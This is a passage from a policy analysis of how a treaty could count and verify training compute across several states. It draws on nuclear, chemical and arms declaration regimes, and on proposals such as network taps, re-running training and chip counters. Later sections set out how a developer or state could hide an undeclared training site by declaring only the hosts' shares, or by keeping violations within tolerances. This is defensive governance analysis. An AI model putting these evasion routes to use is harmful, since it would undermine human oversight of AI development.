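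Negotiators could give the exporting states much larger allowances, but then those states would decide how much training everyone else could do. The diffusion rule's caps would have given the United States some of that power, although they counted chips by destination rather than FLOP by origin. Importing countries would probably object to a treaty that made such a system permanent, and a country that made its own chips would have a strong advantage over one that had to buy them.

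This rule could also be applied to a site with chips from more than one exporting state. If half of A's chips came from F and all the chips ran at the same speed, E would enter 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and F 0.4 × 10^24. If the chips ran at different speeds, A's operator would need records of the work done by each type, which its training software could supply.

A chip's origin would be much harder to establish. An American company may design the chip, a Taiwanese factory may produce it, and a company in a third country may assemble the server and export it. The United States applies its rules to many foreign-made chips because they depend on American technology, while a customs office might record the same chips as Taiwanese. Two governments could then both count the same chip, or each could leave the other to count it. The treaty would have to name one test, such as which state first licensed the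 finished chip for export.

If A's operator secretly resold its chips to a buyer in C, E would still have to count the computation they performed, although it had forbidden the sale and couldn't monitor their use. Stopping the count at an illegal resale would be fairer to E, but then no state would count that unmonitored computation. For these reasons, the chips' origin works better as a check on other figures than as a counting rule. E's export records give an upper limit on the computation that the chips it sent to A could have performed, and A's declaration shouldn't exceed the combined limit for all the chips in A.

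### Whether responsibility would discourage conditions

If E became responsible because it attached conditions and asked for reports, it could avoid responsibility by doing neither. A rival exporter that sold chips to anyone without questions would have less control and less knowledge, so it would answer for less. The treaty would then reward the state that had taken the least care, and its parties would lose one of the few sources of information about chips in non-party countries.

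The effect may be weaker than this suggests. The United States restricts chips for its own security, and it would hardly give China unlimited access to them just to avoid a possible legal claim. But a government could keep its bans and stop asking for the reports that might give it knowledge. American policy already forbids exporters to "self-blind" in this way, and a treaty would need a similar rule for states.

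The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with the incentive to ask less of buyers by making a basic condition compulsory. Article III bars parties from supplying nuclear material or certain equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under international safeguards. A compute agreement could likewise require every exporting party to make buyers declare large runs, to treat a change of use as a new transfer, and to pass what it learns to the treaty body. E would then be in breach if it left out these conditions or ignored a report of a prohibited run. The agreement should also provide that enforcing the conditions doesn't by itself make the buyer's training E's act, so that an exporter gains nothing by asking less.

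## How existing treaties match declarations from two states

If State E licenses a sale of chips to a buyer in State A, both governments can report the sale to the treaty body, which can then compare their reports. Exporting and importing governments already both report transfers of nuclear material, chemicals with military uses and conventional arms. Their reports often disagree, and most of the known causes are clerical.

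Two declarations can be checked against each other only if they describe the same thing. E and A both describe the sale from E to A, but the host states in the example run each report a different part of it. The treaty body would therefore have to add A's 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP to B's 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP rather than compare the two figures.

### How the IAEA matches nuclear shipments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives reports of about 900,000 nuclear material transactions a year, according to Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016), in *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*. About 500,000 of them concern transfers within or between countries. For each shipment, the agency has to find the report of the corresponding receipt, a process called transit matching. An international transfer goes roughly like this:

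1. The sending plant tells its national nuclear authority what it has shipped, giving the batch, the weight, the date and the recipient.
2. That authority passes the details to the IAEA in an inventory change report.
3. The receiving plant and its authority report the arrival, using the sender's weight and preferably the sender's batch name.
4. IAEA software looks for pairs of reports that belong together, and staff examine the ones it can't pair.
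5. The IAEA sends governments lists of unmatched transfers, quarterly for imports and twice a year in a general statement.
6. The national authorities check with their plants and send an explanation or a corrected report.

The receiver first repeats the sender's weight, which makes it much easier for the software to match the two reports. It then reports its own measurement as a correction. A match therefore shows that the two reports concern the same batch, but not that the two plants measured the same amount.

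The software can pair about 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of foreign ones. Staff can still match many of the remaining foreign transfers by hand, so not all of them are disagreements. One likely reason for the gap is that a single government can make all its plants use the same codes and formats, while two governments have to coordinate. Gilligan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones do.

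*Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014) explains that states under comprehensive safeguards must report transfers, while nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily. Some shipments therefore have only one report. For example, one nuclear-weapon state may report sending a shipment that another never reports receiving.

Officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, discussed other difficult cases at a 2016 workshop. In one, a fictional country reported an export, but the ship broke down and returned with the cargo. In another, the code for the foreign recipient belonged to a plant that had already closed. Neither country had broken any rule, but both cases would have left the IAEA with a shipment and no matching receipt.

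Gilligan and colleagues criticise governments for leaving unmatched transfers unresolved for months, years or even decades. They recommend a single contact point in each country, electronic reporting and direct contact between the authorities of regular trading partners. They also suggest that the IAEA list unmatched transfers by country in its annual safeguards report, which would put some pressure on governments to resolve them.

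### When the weights differ

A shipper-receiver difference is the gap between the weight the sender declares and the weight the receiver measures. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an American exporter normally completes only the sender's half of the transaction form, but it also completes the receiver's half if it finds a significant difference. A separate rule requires an American importer to always complete both halves. One company may therefore have completed both halves of a form, so the IAEA still needs the foreign government's report for an independent check.

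Plants also have to compare their books with the material they hold. The European Nuclear Society defines *material unaccounted for* as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the accounts. In a made-up example, a sender declares a batch of 100.0 kg of uranium, with a typical measurement error of 0.3 kg, and the receiving plant weighs it at 99.4 kg. The table shows the plant's account for the year.

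| Entry | Uranium (kg) | Typical error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock counted at the start | 400.0 | 0.5 |
| Received, by the plant's own measurement | 99.4 | 0.2 |
| Shipped out | 150.0 | 0.3 |
| Stock counted at the end | 348.6 | 0.5 |

The shipper-receiver difference is 0.6 kg. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36 kg

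If both plants had measured the same uranium, their results would differ by less than twice this figure (about 0.7 kg) roughly 95% of the time, so a difference of 0.6 kg is not unusual.

The material unaccounted for is the starting stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the final stock:

400.0 + 99.4 − 150.0 − 348.6 = 0.8 kg

The combined error of the four measurements is

√(0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8 kg

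The missing 0.8 kg is no larger than the typical error, so it isn't evidence of theft, though it doesn't rule theft out. A gap of 3 kg would be nearly four times the error, and the plant would have to look for a cause, such as residue in pipes, unrecorded waste, a faulty scale or diversion. If the plant had left the sender's 100.0 kg in its books, the gap would have been 1.4 kg, of which 0.6 kg would have arisen before the plant measured the uranium.

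Larger plants are harder to check this way. With a hundred times as much uranium and the same percentage errors, the typical error would be about 80 kg, and a loss of that size could be mistaken for a measurement error. Safeguards agreements therefore require the IAEA to report the amount of material unaccounted for together with its limits of accuracy. They also require it to supplement the accounts with containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras. The IAEA doesn't have to establish who took any missing material.

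The physical count is the most useful part of this system because two matching reports can both be wrong. The US rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Accounting reports* requires each material balance to be based on an inventory of the material actually present. An inspector could count chips in the same way, but not computation, which leaves no material to measure.

### How often chemical declarations fail to match

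The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three groups called schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. For each chemical in Schedules 2 and 3, each party declares its yearly imports and exports by country. The OPCW's secretariat then compares the exporter's figures with the importer's.

For most transfers above the declaration threshold, the two states' declarations don't match. OPCW (2025) reports that the declarations for 2023 covered 1,613 transfers of these chemicals between parties. Of the 807 above the threshold, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives similar figures for 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers (71%) didn't match.

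The secretariat records a discrepancy only if the gap between the two declarations is larger than the threshold for that chemical, so the recorded discrepancies aren't rounding errors. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals. For Schedule 2 chemicals, it ranges from 1 tonne for most of them down to 1 kg for the most tightly controlled.

In one of the OPCW's own examples, a country declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, and its partner declares imports of 20 tonnes. The gap of 35 tonnes is a discrepancy. The exporter then finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical, which reduces the gap to 15 tonnes. Nobody has explained those 15 tonnes, but the secretariat no longer treats them as a discrepancy.

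Declarations match much better for Schedule 1 chemicals. Parties declared 29 transfers of these chemicals for 2023, and both governments had notified and declared 28 of them. This trade is tiny and closely controlled, so its declarations were always likely to match better. But governments also notify the OPCW of each transfer individually, which avoids many of the problems of comparing yearly totals.

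The comparison doesn't work for trade with countries outside the convention. For 2023, seven parties declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-parties, and the OPCW had no importer's declarations to compare them with. A treaty body would have the same problem with chips sold to State C.

### Why honest declarations disagree

OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the main causes of transfer discrepancies and gives worked examples. Drafting errors are among the most frequent causes.

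| Cause | How the mismatch arises |
|---|---|
| Units and punctuation | A government enters kilograms as tonnes, or reads "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes |
| Dates | A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two states enter it in different years |
| Concentration thresholds | The exporter counts mixtures with more than 10% of the chemical and declares 25.8 tonnes; the importer counts only those above 30% and declares 21 |
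| Weight thresholds | Each government leaves out companies that traded less than 1 tonne, so one declares 1.2 tonnes and the other 2.6 |
| Chemical codes | The exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under one code; the importer declares its two ingredients, 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes, under separate codes |
| Transit countries | The exporter names a country that the shipment only passed through |
| Free ports | The government doesn't know about chemicals that entered or left its free-trade zone |

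The weight thresholds can make two governments' figures differ even when both apply the same rule. If three exporters sell 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7 tonnes to one foreign buyer, the exporting government counts only the first sale because the other two fall below the threshold, while the importing government counts all 2.6 tonnes. Under the convention, governments should add up all the companies' trade before applying the threshold. Small contributions to a training run could be left out of national figures in the same way.

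Some of these causes can produce more than one discrepancy each. The mixture in the table produces three, one for each code, although the two governments agree on the total of 58 tonnes. A shipment at the end of December can produce one discrepancy in the year it leaves and another in the year it arrives. The 567 discrepancies for 2023 therefore probably come from a smaller number of problems.

### What the OPCW does about them

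The secretariat writes to the states concerned, and each state replies on a form that gives the cause and, where necessary, a corrected quantity. The OPCW treats some replies, such as a corrected typing error, as amendments to the original declaration. For a shipment at the end of the year, it deducts the quantity from the discrepancies in both years. A government that has checked its records and found nothing wrong can confirm its original figure, and if both governments do this, the discrepancy remains.

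The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had no agreed definition of "import" and "export" until 2008, when they adopted the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008). The guidelines define both terms as physical movement between countries, excluding transit. The exporter should name the intended destination, and the importer should name the country that dispatched the chemicals, even if they were made elsewhere. These definitions would prevent many mistakes about transit countries if all states followed them, but they are voluntary.

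OPCW (2025) reports that national officials discussed how to resolve discrepancies, and the role of customs services, at a November 2024 meeting with participants from 128 states. The share of discrepancies barely changed between 2019 and 2023, so the definitions and the reply form don't seem to have prevented many new ones, though they may have helped governments explain them afterwards.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

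Since 1993, UN members have been able to report to a voluntary public register their yearly imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. In *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) calls reporting by both importer and exporter "a built-in verification mechanism" but acknowledges that not all the reports match.

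Independent checks have found that few declarations from exporters and importers match. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) examined 50 arms transfers between states that had both submitted reports. The two states' entries matched exactly in five cases and gave different numbers of weapons in six. In the other 39, one of the two governments hadn't listed the transfer.

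Wezeman (2019), in *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017*, compared the individual entries for that year. He counted entries that differed by up to 25% as a match, which is fairly generous.

| Result | Exporters' entries | Importers' entries |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 20 | 20 |
| No match | 61 | 33 |
| No counterpart to compare | 141 | 7 |
| Outside the register's scope, or a mistake in the units | 78 | 23 |
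| Total | 300 | 83 |

Even where a comparison was possible, only 25% of the exporters' entries and 38% of the importers' entries matched. The exporters named 86 recipient countries, but only 33 of them submitted a report, and 15 of those 33 reported no imports.

Participation in the register peaked at 124 states for 2001 and had fallen to 48 for 2017. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* also finds that fewer states report publicly than 10 or 20 years ago. The largest exporters have been more reliable. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that the 20 largest have all published export data through the register or under the Arms Trade Treaty. The register therefore still covers most of the world's arms trade, but often only one of the two states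 in a transfer has reported it.

A legal duty to report seems to help, though many states still don't meet it. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to submit almost the same data as the register, and 54 of the 89 states with that duty (61%) had reported for 2017 by March 2019, nine months after the deadline. Only 36 of the treaty's parties had also reported to the register, so the higher rate isn't just because the treaty attracts more open governments.

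Several errors arose because governments disagreed about what counts as a delivery. Britain reported eight Typhoon aircraft for Saudi Arabia in 2014, while the manufacturer reported eleven, because the British government gives a yearly average based on export licences. The United States handed over several F-16s to Iraq in 2014 but didn't report them, possibly because the aircraft weren't flown to Iraq until 2015. SIPRI also found that the United States had reported 20 F-16s for Egypt in 2013, although it had delivered only eight before suspending the rest. Wezeman adds that Japan had evidently entered its imports as exports.

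### What follows a mismatch

The three systems differ most in what happens after someone notices a mismatch.

| | Nuclear material | Chemicals | Conventional arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain it | The national authorities that the IAEA asks | The states to which the OPCW secretariat writes | Nobody |
| Tolerance | Depends on measurement error | 1 kg to 30 tonnes, depending on the chemical | None set; Wezeman allowed 25% |
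| Can an inspection follow? | Yes, through routine or special inspections | Yes, if a party requests a challenge inspection | No |

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection if it considers the information from a state and from routine inspections inadequate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification, which the other party must give within ten days, or request a challenge inspection. The OPCW received no such request in 2024, although the declarations it received that year contained 567 discrepancies.

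Nobody seems to have published a count of how many mismatches came from violations. Most of the causes on the OPCW's list are innocent, but a government could cite one of them to cover up a violation. A state that leaves a transfer out of its report to the UN Register hasn't broken a rule, so a mismatch there would hardly ever reveal a violation.

The OPCW's industrial inspections give some indirect evidence that errors in declarations are common. Inspectors made 200 visits in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", the term for unresolved doubts about compliance. But after 108 of the visits, they recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and three visits were unnecessary because the state had declared the site by mistake. These visits didn't test the mismatched transfers, however, because the OPCW selects many of the sites at random.

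The IAEA found the best-known nuclear discrepancy in 1992 by analysing samples from North Korea, not by comparing two states' reports. It concluded that the country had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. The agency asked for a special inspection in 1993, and North Korea refused.

Double reporting also can't reveal a transfer that both governments leave out. Neither Britain nor Ireland reported to the UN Register an armed patrol ship that Britain delivered to Ireland in 2014, although the sale was not secret. SIPRI noticed the omission only because it also collects information from other sources.

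## Adding national declarations into one run total

Suppose the treaty body receives three declarations about the example run. State A reports 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, State B reports 1.75 × 10^24 and State D reports 2.0 × 10^24. State C, a non-party, reports nothing. The figures add up to 4.55 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the size of the run, although nobody has lied. A measured the work at its site, B multiplied its chips' top speed by the hours they ran, and D passed on the developer's total for all sites.

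Each of these figures describes something different, so the treaty body must find out what each one covers before adding them together. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes, and propose accounting principles that companies in different jurisdictions could apply consistently.

### What each declaration should contain

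The table lists the fields a site's declaration would need, with State A's entries.

| Field | State A's entry | Why the treaty body needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | The same code that B and D use | To group declarations of one run |
| Scope | One site's share | To avoid adding a total to its own parts |
| Chips | 390 H100s, with serial numbers | To calculate the most the site could have done |
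| Chip-hours | About 562,000 | To check the FLOP figure |
| Number format | 16-bit | To count all sites' operations in the same way |
| FLOP and utilisation | 0.8 × 10^24, measured; 40% of peak speed | To tell work done from capacity |
| Dates | Days 1 to 60 | To spot late arrivals and unfinished work |
| Model fingerprints | One from the start, one from the end | To confirm which model the site trained |

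A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but almost any change to the file gives a different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. If A and B start from identical copies of a model, their first fingerprints match even if the developer gave them different run identifiers. If B continues training from A's saved copy, B's first fingerprint matches A's last.

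A mismatch proves much less than a match, because slightly altering a single parameter would change the fingerprint. Where sites don't wait for one another, as in Google's newer software, their copies of the model may differ at any given moment, so the treaty body would also need fingerprints of the merged copy.

### What two proposals would collect

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues mainly covers hardware. Each party must submit a register of its clusters larger than 16 H100s within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update it every 90 days. A party must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval. When chips go from one party to another, both governments coordinate with the treaty body on the route, custody and receipt. Article IV also requires a report on each run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts.

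*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log to show how much of a company's compute goes to making AI more capable and how much goes to other work, such as serving customers. The company would record each job in chip-hours, convert different chips to H100-equivalents and estimate how much capacity stood idle. It would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. In the paper's example, 64% of the compute goes to research and development that improves capabilities, and 7% is idle.

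| Field | Chip register | Transfer notice | Run report | Dean and Larsen's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | No | No | Not specified | No, but it links related jobs |
| Site | Yes | Route of the chips | Not specified | No |
| Chip type | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Chip-hours | No | No | Not specified | Yes |
| FLOP | No | No | Estimated total | No |
| Number format | No | No | Only through the code | Only through the code |
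| Timing | Every 90 days | 14 days before a move | Before training | Time window of each job |
| Model fingerprint | No | No | No, but the treaty body may request saved copies | No |

Together these records contain most of what the treaty body needs, but nothing connects them. The register would show 390 chips in A, while the log would show the developer's chip-hours but not the country they came from. The run report's list of contents isn't exhaustive, so the treaty body could add an identifier and a breakdown by site without amending the draft.

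The log's two-week interval would suit the example run well. By day 28 the three sites together would have performed 0.93 × 10^24 FLOP, and the run would cross the ceiling two days later. The hardware register could go without an update for the whole of a 60-day run.

### From three figures to one total

With those fields in place, the treaty body could reconcile the declarations like this:

1. Group declarations that share a run identifier or a model fingerprint.
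2. Separate figures for one site from figures for the whole run.
3. Convert each site's figure to operations actually performed, using one rule for number formats.
4. Check the result against what the site's registered chips could have done.
5. Add the sites' figures and compare the sum with the developer's total.
6. Ask the governments to explain any gap larger than the likely error, and inspect if they can't.

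B's figure needs the most work. Its 340 H100s have a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and the run lasted 5.2 × 10^6 seconds:

340 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP

Chips don't reach their peak speed in training, partly because they have to wait for data. The fraction of peak speed they reach is called utilisation. At the 40% utilisation assumed throughout the example, B's share is 1.75 × 10^24 × 0.4 = 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

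But B's figure of 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP could also have been correct. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, training with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. They call those settings realistic but optimistic. Each chip would perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, the same as its 16-bit peak. At that rate, B's 340 chips would perform 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP in two months. The treaty body therefore can't correct B's figure until it knows which number format B used and whether B measured the utilisation.

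Converting number formats can also create a false gap. The draft counts 16-bit equivalents or actual operations, whichever is higher, so a 32-bit operation presumably counts as two. If B had used 32-bit numbers, its 0.7 × 10^24 operations would count as 1.4 × 10^24. The developer's formula, based on parameters and tokens, would still give 2.0 × 10^24 for the whole run, so A and B together would appear to have done more than the total. Each declaration should therefore give the unconverted number of operations and the format, and the treaty body should do the conversion.

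The table shows the reconciliation in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| State | Declared | Basis of the figure | Entered in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Measured at the site | 0.8 |
| B | 1.75 | Peak speed | 0.7 |
| C | Nothing | None | Unknown |
| D | 2.0 | Whole run | Not added |
| Sum | 4.55 | | 1.5 |

The remaining 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP is evidence of an undeclared site, but not of its location. State E's export records might help locate it, because the roughly 240 H100s that E licensed for C could have done that much work in two months. D's figure might instead be the estimate from before the run. If the developer stopped early, after 7.5 trillion tokens, the true total would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and there would be no missing site. D would need to confirm the final figure.

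B's utilisation could also have been higher than 40%, but it would have had to be 69% to close the gap. At 50%, 0.325 × 10^24 FLOP would still be missing.

The gap is only meaningful if the figures are fairly accurate. If D's total and the hosts' sum could each be wrong by a fraction e, errors alone can't explain the gap as long as

2.0 × (1 − e) > 1.5 × (1 + e)

This requires e to be below about 14%, so the 30% error that the EU allows in providers' estimates would be too large. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. With a 6% error, at least 0.29 × 10^24 FLOP would remain unexplained. But their estimate concerns how a company divides its compute between activities, so it may not apply to the size of a single run.

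### If D's figure is too low

The calculation above reveals C's site only because D told the truth. The table shows what would happen if A and B reported correctly but D's developer lied to its government, or D lied to the treaty body. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Actual work in A, B and C | D declares | Hosts' sum | What the treaty body would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | The run is over the ceiling and a site is missing |
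| 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | The run is over the ceiling, but all the sites are known |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | At least one declaration is wrong |
| 0.5, 0.4, 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The run is lawful and the declarations agree |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous, because a run of twice the permitted size passes every step of the reconciliation if the developer knows the hosts' shares and declares their sum. Dean and Larsen list "external compute" among the loopholes that worry them most, and recommend that companies explicitly state that they aren't exploiting it. If D required such a statement, the developer would have to lie about the site as well as the total.

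An inspector might detect the lie from the training software's data in A and B. The logs there can include step counts from the site in C, and the merged updates contain C's work. In the earlier one-parameter example, all three sites began the next round at 0.46, but averaging only A's and B's changes would have given 0.45. An inspector who knew the merging rule and had those two changes could tell that someone else had contributed.

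C's 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 530 H100s two months. E could narrow the search by checking its chip records for sales of roughly that size, though the records wouldn't show which job the chips did.

Inspecting A and B wouldn't expose the lie by itself, because their figures are correct. The same is true of re-running a sample of their training. For that check, an inspector takes a saved copy of the model, repeats the next few steps with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If each round lasted 38 minutes, as in INTELLECT-1, a 60-day run would have about 2,270 rounds. If the developer had falsified 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one with a probability of

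1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Re-running 60 rounds would take less than 3% of the site's original compute, but it would confirm only what happened in the sampled rounds at that site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes undeclared work on declared clusters from work on undeclared clusters. Re-running training mainly helps detect the first. To find C's site, the treaty body would need the logs of exchanged updates, chip tracking or intelligence.

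### Comparing records without code or weights

Governments and companies would resist handing over the files that make these checks possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that full declarations of compute use would contain AI companies' algorithms and model weights, which are their core secrets. Declarations of who owns which chips would be much less useful to a rival. Scher and colleagues would give the treaty body's staff supervised access to the training data, but adding up the sites' shares doesn't require the data or any code.

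A neutral body could reconcile the declarations using only identifiers, chip-hours, number formats, FLOP counts, dates and fingerprints. It wouldn't need to see any of the model's parameters to establish that A and B had trained the same model. But it couldn't verify A's FLOP figure, because a fingerprint doesn't show how much computation produced the file.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a way to test such claims without taking secrets out of the building:

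1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, calculate hashes of it and send only the hashes to the inspecting side.
2. The data centre keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and a record of what each part was.
3. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random.
4. The data centre puts the matching data into an isolated set of computers on its own premises. One side trusts one computer, the other side trusts another, and a third party trusts a third.
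5. Each computer checks the data against the hashes and repeats the work. Only the verdict leaves the room, and only if they agree.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) develops a similar method to show that a cluster ran no undeclared work. It leaves open whether the declared work was lawful.

The method is harder to apply to several sites. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, an online discussion of Cankaya's draft, a reader proposed monitoring every authorised site and matching hashes of the data leaving one site with hashes of the data arriving at another. Unmatched traffic would be a sign of an undeclared site. Cankaya replied that links between data centres are hard to secure and carry too much data to capture cheaply, and suggested sampling them at random.

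Data volume is less of a problem in the kind of run described here. Sending a compressed update of under one gigabyte every 38 minutes averages about 3.5 megabits a second, which is easy to record. Securing the links would still be difficult, and the hashes would match only if nothing repackaged the data on the way.

### How ready the checks are

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors have technically viable ways to measure compute, for example from operations per second or the links between devices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more cautious because they assume a well-resourced government is trying to cheat. They think physical inspections could start immediately but most other methods need years of research and development.

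| Check | Readiness | Main weakness or known error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Possible now, according to Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors need access, which C can refuse |
| Billing records | Usable now, according to Ansari | Nobody combines different providers' records |
| Electricity use | Usable now for rough estimates, according to Ansari | No published rate of false alarms |
| FLOP counters on chips | Secure versions still need research, according to Ansari | Existing counters are for debugging and aren't tamper-resistant |
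| Network taps | Cankaya thinks existing components could be enough | Training traffic is harder to capture than traffic from answering users |
| Re-running training | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, according to Scher and Thiergart | Nobody seems to have published an error rate |

Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre operator shows what its chips did and then argues that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. If A could account for 90% of its 562,000 chip-hours, the other 56,000 would be enough for about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is far below the ceiling, but eight times the level at which the draft requires approval. It could also be a small part of a larger run elsewhere.

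Secure counters would give the treaty body a measured figure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example of counting FLOP across several chips, with a separate protected processor supervising each chip. Ansari reports that this kind of design could prevent double counting. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

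*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how to monitor chips without trustworthy counters. The method runs test calculations on the chips and uses timing and memory measurements as signs of how busy they are. These signals correlate with real activity, so they might expose a site that falsely claimed its chips were idle, but they don't give a FLOP total.

People working on re-running disagree about whether repeating a computation will give exactly the same result. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a critic argued that one unpredictable component in the software or data pipeline could change the outcome. Cankaya replied that models answering users usually do give identical results under fixed conditions. The critic agreed but maintained that training is harder to repeat. An inspector could accept small differences, but would first need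 to know how much results usually differ when no one has cheated.

Cankaya acknowledges that a mismatch doesn't show whether cheating or a technical fault caused it. He wants both sides to test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on stages of disclosure and investigation. He also doubts that checking only a model's total FLOP is enough to catch secret development. His design is meant for broader rules, such as bans on particular uses of AI, but the last row of the table on D's false declarations supports his doubt even for a simple compute ceiling.

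Another objection in the discussion is that a cheater could keep violations small enough to pass as ordinary errors. In the example run, a 6% tolerance on D's total would leave room for 0.12 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work. A 30% tolerance would leave room for 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than all the work done at C's site.
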